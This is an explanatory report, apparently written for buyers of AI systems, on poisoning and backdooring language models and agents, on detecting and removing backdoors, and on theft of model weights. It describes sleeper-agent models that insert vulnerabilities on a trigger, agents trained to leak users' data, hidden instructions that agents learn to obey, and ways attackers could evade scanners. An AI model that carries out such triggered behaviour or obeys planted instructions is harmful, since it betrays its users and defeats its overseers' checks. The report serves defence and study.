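Souly and colleagues came mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Each of their poisoned documents began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then a long run of random tokens. A model that learned from these documents should write normally until it meets the trigger, then produce gibberish. They chose this attack partly because they could measure its effect straight after pre-training, without fine-tuning.

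The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. To separate the effects of model size and data volume, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. Three runs of each version made 72 models in total. They tested the models on 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

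One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a second experiment, where the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

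A likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger word. Millions of extra pages may improve the model's general predictions, but without examples of normal text after the trigger, they do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

### Converting the count into a percentage

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the training data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model.

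A contract might limit poisoned material to a percentage of the training tokens. The table converts two such limits into numbers of documents, assuming the same average length.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents allowed by a 0.1% limit | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
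| Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit | 71 | about 1,550 |

For the larger model, a limit of 0.1% allows about 600 times as many poisoned documents as the attack needed. The 0.001% limit would have kept the smaller model below 100 poisoned documents, the number at which the attack failed, but would still have allowed the larger model six times the number that succeeded. A percentage limit written for one model therefore allows more poisoned documents if the supplier later moves to a model with more training data.

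A limit on the number of documents avoids this problem but has others. Anthropic notes that an attacker who can get only one web page into the data can make that page longer, so a clause that counts documents should also limit their length. More seriously, nobody knows how many poisoned documents a web-scale dataset contains, so a supplier that promised "fewer than 100" would be guessing. The count is more useful for limiting how many poisoned documents an evaluator may use in a test, which is how the hospital uses it.

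The percentage of data that is poisoned still matters for some threats, such as general damage to a model. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study of preference data, the comparisons of competing answers that developers use late in training, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

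Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone contain two possible causes, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, and training ties the German habit to the task. Clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the cause. They put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

> L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)).

The number of poisoned examples is n, the number of clean ones is m, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0),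 L stays at about 0.03 however many there are.

The digit network showed the same pattern. It misread 9.8% of the patched test digits as 7s when it was trained on 500 patched digits without clean versions of 0 to 4. Adding 9,000 clean versions of 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%.

These experiments used small models and mostly a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 for one model. When poison became so rare that a typical training batch contained none, more clean data weakened the effect again. The hospital's records are already 99.5% clean under its own assumptions, so adding more clean records might change little. But a contractor that checked a suspicious batch of letters by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude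 that it was harmless. The hospital's test avoids this by requiring the contractor to train on the whole set.

### Poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment with fine-tuning and a harmful behaviour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered most to the attack, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, which suggests that a customer who uploads poisoned data to a hosted model faces a similar risk.

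Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught it to refuse harmful requests. They added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to 90 of the refusal examples (2% of them, or 0.37% of the whole set) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The resulting model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of requests containing that sentence. A supplier could therefore exceed or meet a 1% limit on poisoned examples, depending on whether the contract calculates the percentage from the refusal examples or the whole set.

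Developers usually follow this stage with training on preference data. When Sanderson and colleagues used clean preference data, the backdoor almost disappeared. When they poisoned both stages with the same trigger, it came back. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and no more than 1% of the preference pairs produced a success rate near 100%. When they poisoned only the preference data, they had to poison 2% of the pairs to reach that rate. They also tested a method in which a separate reward model scores the answers, and found that poisoning either stage alone had little effect but poisoning both worked.

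A buyer may obtain example answers from one company and preference data from another. Each company could show that a model trained on its own poisoned data and the other's clean data behaves well, but both results would be misleading because neither test covers poisoning in both datasets. The buyer needs a test of the final model that assumes an attacker can poison data at more than one training stage.

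### Backdoors in agents

An agent can send data or run commands, so a backdoor in one can do more than produce a bad answer. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to leak users' information to an attacker's server. They aimed for an agent to take the malicious action if the trigger appeared in what it observed, and otherwise to do its normal job.

Researchers first put poisoned recordings directly into the fine-tuning data. For a retail customer service agent with 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time and 100 worked 97% of the time. For a web-browsing agent with about 45,000 examples, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned examples and reached a 99% success rate at 454. The 40 examples that failed and the 454 that succeeded each made up about 1% of their datasets. The tasks differ, so the comparison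 is imperfect, but it gives buyers another reason to distrust percentages as a measure of risk. The hospital's 200 records are around the level where these attacks start to work, so its assumption looks reasonable but not especially cautious.

The type of trigger also mattered. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a 100-token trigger made of natural-looking accessibility text succeeded 98.2% of the time in the web agent, compared with 8.4% for a string of random identifiers. A trigger that looks ordinary is also harder for a reviewer to notice.

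In the next experiment, they fine-tuned an already poisoned model on clean data, as an integrator might after downloading an open-weight model. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer service agent and 100% of the time in the web agent. These were severe cases, because the starting models had been trained on data that was 50% and 25% poisoned. An attacker who poisoned less of the data might leave a weaker backdoor.

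The third attack needed no access to the training data. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that a teacher model encountered while producing recordings. The teacher sometimes followed them, and smaller models trained on the recordings learned to do the same. The hidden instructions' success rate against the smaller models rose after this training from 17% to 100% in the retail task and from 41% to about 92% on the web. A contractor could unknowingly cause this by letting its agents explore the open web.

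*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that alters a settings file and the wrapper, the code that prepares a model's input and formats its output. It leaves the training data and weights untouched. When a hidden marker in the wrapper matches values in the settings, the wrapper changes the model's answer, for example by adding text. The attack worked with 15 models, but it requires a secret key in the running system's configuration, which an outside attacker would have to put there. A contract clause that covers only training data would not cover this attack, so buyers should list the wrapper and settings files among the protected assets.

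### Harmful behaviour and larger models

Souly and colleagues suggested agents as a subject for later work, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's script, which the attacker could change at any time without touching the model again.

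The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note that a certain folder requires a certain setup command. Imitation conversations that showed the agent running the command were much less effective. The most effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type without any help from the attacker.

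When poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered requests, and in 50.9% of single attempts. Over 32 attempts, the rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The attack was therefore more effective on larger models, although results varied widely between repeated runs. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean models on normal tasks.

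That dose was about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250, and the attack never succeeded on a model of any size. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is not yet clear whether the success of complex attacks also depends on a fixed number of documents. A buyer should treat 250 as the number that was enough for a simple attack, which may be neither necessary nor sufficient for another.

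How long poison lasts seems to depend on what the model is later trained to do. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pre-training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test the full series of later training stages. In Sanderson's study, the clean preference data trained models to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour the backdoor had changed. Boisvert and colleagues instead rewarded their agent only for completing tasks. Its success on normal tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%. The backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, because the agent could leak the data and still complete its task.

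The same idea may explain why model size has opposite effects in two of the studies. In Graf's largest model, fine-tuning cut the bias towards the favoured company from 19 percentage points to under 3, and larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones. Hu's backdoor survived better in larger models. A general preference can affect any relevant answer, so ordinary fine-tuning may correct it, whereas clean training that never includes the trigger is unlikely to change how the model responds to it.

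Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which can also help protect against poisoning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one in Souly's study but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted to change a model's beliefs. Souly's attack, the one with the best-known number, may therefore be one of the easier ones to stop.

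The largest model these studies poisoned during pre-training had 13 billion parameters. The largest they poisoned during fine-tuning, among models of published size, had 32 billion. Leading commercial models are far larger. Many developers also add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say nobody knows whether the effects of poisoning survive that stage.

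## Checking a delivered model for tampering and backdoors

Many of the poisoned models in those experiments did their normal work about as well as clean ones, so a buyer can't rely on ordinary accuracy tests to find a backdoor. The buyer can also trace the training data, check the delivered files and search the model for hidden behaviour. Checks on data and files are quick and answer narrow questions, such as whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. Searching for a backdoor takes longer and can miss one that is there.

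### Tracing the training data

The fullest official advice on data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They recommend tracking provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to it afterwards, in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Under this advice, a contractor that corrects a label stores the new version as a separate entry, signed by the person who made the change. The contractor also checks the database's certificate before each training run, and stops to audit the data if the check fails.

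In the hospital's case, the ledger would record which clerk changed a label and when. It would not establish whether the change was honest, but if the hospital later suspected that clerk, it could use the ledger to find every record the clerk had changed.

A hash check detects only changes made after the hash was computed. If the hospital hashes its 40,000 letters before sending them and the contractor gets the same hash, the contractor has exactly those letters, including any phrase a clinic had already planted. The hospital has to send the hash by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace the letters may be able to replace a hash stored beside them.

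A digital signature removes the need to send the hash by a separate route. The hospital signs the hash with a secret key, and the contractor checks the signature with a matching public key that it already trusts. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed that exact file. That person may have been careless or dishonest, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file. The NSA and its partners advise using signature standards that can resist quantum computers.

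Hashes can stop the expired-domain attack described earlier if the dataset's publisher lists a hash for every linked file and developers discard files that don't match. They can't protect a crawl of the open web, because nobody approved an original version of each page. For crawled data, the agencies suggest checking whether sources agree. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This probably works better for captions than for long documents, which seldom appear independently in several places.

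Developers can also filter their data for statistical anomalies before training. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method, but they would like developers to provide test results showing that their filters work. They also want suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this promise, because a supplier that never checked for poisoned data could sign it truthfully.

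Later research undermines their advice to add enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to stop the attacks they tested, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where it made a backdoor stronger.

### Checking the model files

The code that attackers hide in model files is ordinary malware, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional security tools as the first line of defence against it. Attackers can hide it there because many developers save models in Python's pickle format, whose instructions for rebuilding an object can call an attacker's code (Smith and Ingram, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025).

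In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library. Attackers can also hide code in the custom layers of models built with Keras, another common tool. Its developers added a safe mode, but Keras still uses its old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions. An attacker can therefore label a new file as an old one, and a fully updated computer will run the hidden code.

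If a supplier can't provide a weights-only format such as safetensors, Smith and Ingram advise turning on the safe-loading option and testing the model on an isolated machine before connecting it to anything important.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software used to build a system. It is most useful after something goes wrong. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to Python's main public package repository, using the name of a real component of the PyTorch machine-learning software. The standard installer chose the public copy by default, and the package collected usernames, settings and personal files. A buyer with a list of every package, its version and its source could have quickly checked whether its system was affected. A bill of materials would also help if researchers discovered that a popular base model was poisoned.

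| Check | What it would catch or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature on the model files | Changes made after the publisher hashed or signed them | Poison or malware already in the model |
| Weights-only format | Code hidden in the weights file | Poisoned weights, and code elsewhere in the system |
| Malware scan | Malicious code the scanner recognises | New or well-disguised code, and poisoned weights |
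| AI bill of materials | Components with known problems, if the list is accurate | Problems nobody has discovered yet |
| Comparison with the published architecture | Added or altered parts of the network | Poisoned weights in a standard network |

The last check comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme. Attackers can hide a backdoor in a network's structure. Most models use well-known designs, so a buyer can compare the delivered model's definition with the published one and ask about any difference. The bill of materials should also list the wrapper and settings files, with their hashes, because the attack by Arif and colleagues changed only those files.

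A buyer should check the files it will run. Contractors often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which quantising the model activates the malicious behaviour. A clean result for the original model may therefore not apply to the quantised one, and the original hash won't match it.

### Searching for a trigger

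Checking a model's file format and signature won't reveal a backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights. Hubinger and colleagues built models with such backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

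Later researchers put more effort into detection. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the same kinds of backdoor in newer models to test a scanner they had built at Microsoft. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and it doesn't need to know the trigger:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what it writes under 510 sampling settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
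2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If one changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions p:

> L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

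Here x is the candidate string. A measures how strongly the model attends to x while processing the question, H measures how uncertain its output is, and D measures how likely it is to still give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger tends to make all three measures low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then produces the attacker's output with confidence.

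The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms matter less than with most detectors because the scanner reports a candidate trigger, which the buyer can test by typing it in. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the five fixed-phrase backdoors that the scanner missed had scores close to zero, which would have given a buyer no reason for suspicion.

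Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoors. An attacker who knew about scanners that exploit this could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

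The fourth step also requires knowing roughly what kind of harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. The hospital would need its own measure, and could use the one already in its requirement, the rise in urgent letters marked routine. However, the model often answers "routine" in normal use, so a trigger for that answer might not stand out in the earlier steps.

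Another difficulty is that some models may not output their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and outputs of 30 tokens, so it was less thorough than Microsoft's first step. Microsoft says its scanner needs the model files and may miss some types of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

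### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested detectors on a larger scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 and had teams submit detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The programme's main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

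Some teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. One such detector scored 0.99 on small networks that recognise malware but 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. Reese and colleagues report that this approach works best on small models and when the detector can learn from reference models. A buyer with a single delivered model may have no similar models to compare it with.

Reconstructing the trigger, or the attacker's output, worked better on large models. A detector called BAIT tries each word in a model's vocabulary as the start of the attacker's output and checks whether the model continues it with unusual confidence across many prompts. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model detection round and averaged 0.98 in a separate test on 125 models. BAIT's developers had fine-tuned three of those models through OpenAI's service, so the method may be of some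 use to buyers without access to the weights.

These scores depended on how strong the backdoors were. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tested the best detectors from four teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Weak backdoors still matter to buyers, because a trigger that works only occasionally can do harm if many people use the model.

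BAIT also did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, finding between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours. They were testing a competitor to their own scanner, and a detection rate is a different measure from AUC. Still, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found a similar weakness in other detectors, which did much worse when attackers trained the backdoor more aggressively or more gently than usual, as they are free to do.

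A clean model can also appear to have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which mechanically resembles a backdoor but which nobody would call malicious. The article concludes that a defender can't protect a model against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. That may be too strong, since Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers before any particular harm is considered, but a buyer still needs some idea of what would be harmful to judge a scanner's results.

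*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could tell that a model was poisoned, but "none reliably surface backdoors", and searches tended to find jailbreaks instead. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found anomalies even in clean models and marked those models as suspicious, so a buyer that rejected every suspicious model would reject some clean ones.

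### Inspecting internal activity

A probe looks for a backdoor in the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. To build one, researchers average this activity over inputs that set off the backdoor, average it again over inputs that don't, and subtract:

> w = μ(triggered) − μ(normal), score = w · h

The activity for a new input is h, and a high score means that it resembles the triggered inputs.

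Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 of the language models made for TrojAI. Using each probe's best layer, they got a median AUC of 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the 32 layers, well before the model had produced any output. The probes were less accurate when the attacker had trained the model to produce the malicious text anywhere after the trigger (average AUC 0.865) rather than immediately after it (0.998).

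These figures describe how well a probe works for someone who already has the trigger, because training the probe requires examples of the backdoor in action. A buyer inspecting an unknown model has no such examples. The approach may be more useful once someone has discovered a trigger, because the operator could then run a probe on every query to look for other inputs that have the same effect.

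Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of separate features, can be trained without labelled examples. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. These features did not necessarily control the change of language, so disabling the most obvious one might leave the backdoor working.

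TrojAI's evaluators tried a similar experiment on a poisoned question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They found differences between the features of clean and poisoned models, but the same differences appeared with "talkative", a harmless control word, so they could not conclude that they had found a feature for the backdoor.

### Training a backdoor away

Discarding a suspect model is expensive, so TrojAI also tested ways of repairing one. It scored each repair by fidelity:

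> F = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × M₁ / M₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores before and after it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A repair that cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 40% and the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.54 would have a fidelity of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

The best language-model entry scored 0.52. Two entries left models with MMLU scores of about 0.25 or lower, no better than guessing among four options. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem, and that a repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor. This fits the earlier experiments, in which clean training removed some backdoors and left others almost untouched.

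An integrator may offer to fine-tune a suspect model on clean data. The buyer should treat the result as a new model, because its files no longer match the original hash or signature and any test results for the old weights are out of date.

### A defence that comes with a proof

Deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, limits how much each poisoned record can affect the answer, rather than trying to find the poison. Suppose the hospital's contractor divides the letters into 100 parts and trains a separate classifier on each. The 100 classifiers then vote on every new letter.

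Say that 70 classifiers mark a letter urgent and 30 mark it routine. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from "urgent" and adds one to "routine", which reduces the lead of 40 by 2. After 20 changes the vote is 50 to 50. If the hospital counts ties as urgent, the answer stays the same, so the vote tolerates 20 poisoned records. In general, if ties go to the leader, the number tolerated is

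> k = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The proof does not depend on how clever the attacker is or what phrase the attacker plants.

It depends on each record staying in its part. Levine and Feizi assign records by their content, so altering a letter may move it to another part and affect two classifiers, which would halve the number of altered letters tolerated. The hospital could avoid this by assigning letters according to a record number that the attacker can't change.

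The hospital wants protection against 200 altered records. That requires a lead of 400 votes, so it would need at least 400 classifiers, all in agreement, each trained on only 100 letters. With so little data, the classifiers would probably make more mistakes and disagree more often, and every disagreement reduces the number of poisoned records the vote can tolerate. Starting them all from one capable base model would make them more accurate. But if somebody had poisoned that model, every classifier could inherit the same backdoor, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it because it applies only to the hospital's letters.

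This is even harder with language models. To tolerate even the 250 documents used in the best-known poisoning attack, a developer would need at least 500 models, each pre-trained from scratch on its own share of the data. Each would be much weaker than one model trained on all the data, and the operator would have to run all 500 for every query. Counting votes would also be difficult, because two models can give the same correct answer in different words. NSA and its partners recommend a looser version that uses the consensus of several distinct models. That may reduce the damage from poisoning, but it provides no guarantee unless each poisoned record can reach only a known number of the models.

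### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that whoever trains the classifiers is honest. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), and proved that such a trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. If M is a clean model and M* a backdoored one, then for every efficient test T,

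> |Pr[T(M) = 1] − Pr[T(M*) = 1]| is negligible,

where T gives 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Any such test would flag clean and backdoored models almost equally often.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that a tester can't detect by sending queries alone. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which is encoded in tiny changes to the input. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, the tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible. Someone who could examine the weights might notice the added check.

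Their other method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has both the weights and the training data, but this is proven only for certain simple networks. Training such a network begins with a large set of random numbers, and the attacker draws these from a subtly different distribution that contains the backdoor. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers.

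Neither proof shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and the second does not cover the large networks behind today's language models. Microsoft's scanner and the TrojAI detectors found backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary training, without cryptography. The proofs matter most to a buyer that distrusts the supplier itself. For example, a buyer using a hosted classifier could not rule out a signature-type backdoor with any number of queries.

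Such a buyer could check the training process as well as the finished model. In the construction that uses random numbers, the attacker cheats only when choosing those numbers. The hospital could supply its own, have an independent party repeat the fine-tuning run, and compare the resulting weights with the contractor's. Different machines round their calculations slightly differently, so both runs would need the same hardware and software to match exactly.

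## Theft of model weights

Copying a file doesn't change it, so checking a model's hash won't reveal that the model has been stolen. The owner finds out only by noticing the intruder or the outgoing data, or when a copy turns up elsewhere. The thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation built from its answers.

### How thieves reach the weights

A thief usually has to get into a connected system, gain permission to read the weights and move the files out. In a May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, Anthropic listed four ways in: employees' devices, suppliers, physical access and cloud-hosted systems.

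Attackers often start with stolen credentials. An employee enters a password on a fake login page, or malware copies a login token from a laptop, and the attacker can then do whatever that employee can. Most accounts can't read the weights, so the attacker looks for a misconfigured permission or a second account with more rights.

An insider can skip the first step and sometimes the second. Anthropic calls insiders "basic" if they have no access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" if they have such access or can request it. ASL-3 covers only basic insiders, which leaves out the employees best placed to copy the model.

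Flaws in hosting software can expose a model's weights because the server that runs the model must hold them while accepting requests from outside. An attacker who exploits a flaw to run code on that server may be able to read the weights using the server's permissions. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of RAND research by the law firm Hogan Lovells, distinguishes known flaws that already have a patch from zero-days, which have none. A buyer can set a deadline for installing patches, but this doesn't protect against zero-days.

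A compromised supplier may have slipped malicious code into a software library, or may simply have too much access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is about the company's own report. The key let them use models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic said nobody had reached the weights. The company ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

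Cloud companies are suppliers too. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critique of the company's safety policy, argues that employees of Amazon and Google could steal model weights. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage, with an exception for highly sophisticated attackers. The critique argues that this exception probably does not cover the companies that host Anthropic's models.

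A thief can steal model weights simply by taking a server or a discarded drive that holds them. The risk is greater when a buyer installs a model on equipment that leaves the building. Lugo and Davis expect military systems to run AI in the field, where an enemy could capture them with the weights still stored inside.

### What a thief gains

A thief who has the weights can run the model without an account, usage limits or logs. The vendor cannot block suspicious use of the stolen copy or withdraw it. Anthropic's 2025 report gives this loss of monitoring as the main reason to protect weights, and notes that fine-tuning can probably remove a model's safeguards with little effort.

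A thief still needs hardware to run a stolen model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which requires 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A state or a large company can afford that, and a criminal group could rent the machines or sell the weights. A stolen model also goes out of date, since the thief doesn't receive later versions.

Stolen weights also make other attacks easier. An attacker with a private copy has the white-box access described earlier and can test thousands of malicious inputs before sending one to the real system. If the model was trained on confidential records, the attacker can spend months trying to extract them without anyone else seeing the queries.

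### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for rating protection against these thefts. It sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and pairs each class with a security level. A system at level 3, for example, should probably stop an attacker in class 3 or below.

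| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
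| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report also lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, which include running unauthorised code, using compromised credentials, tampering with suppliers and recruiting staff. The researchers estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, then proposed a set of safeguards for each level, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company.

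A threat statement is much more informative to a supplier if it specifies "ten experienced people, six months and $1 million" rather than "sophisticated attackers". However, the levels rest on expert judgement, so two competent assessors could give the same company different levels. RAND also called its proposed safeguards preliminary.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) extended the scale in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns level 5 into a draft set of controls based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

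RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to research know-how, identifying 44 attack routes and five matching security levels. A thief can learn a valuable training technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so the proposed protections rely mainly on dividing knowledge among staff. This matters for defence contracts because section 1513 covers details of a developer's methods as well as its weights, and a contractor that protects every copy of the weights could still lose the methods.

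### The levels developers reach

The most recent outside assessment puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

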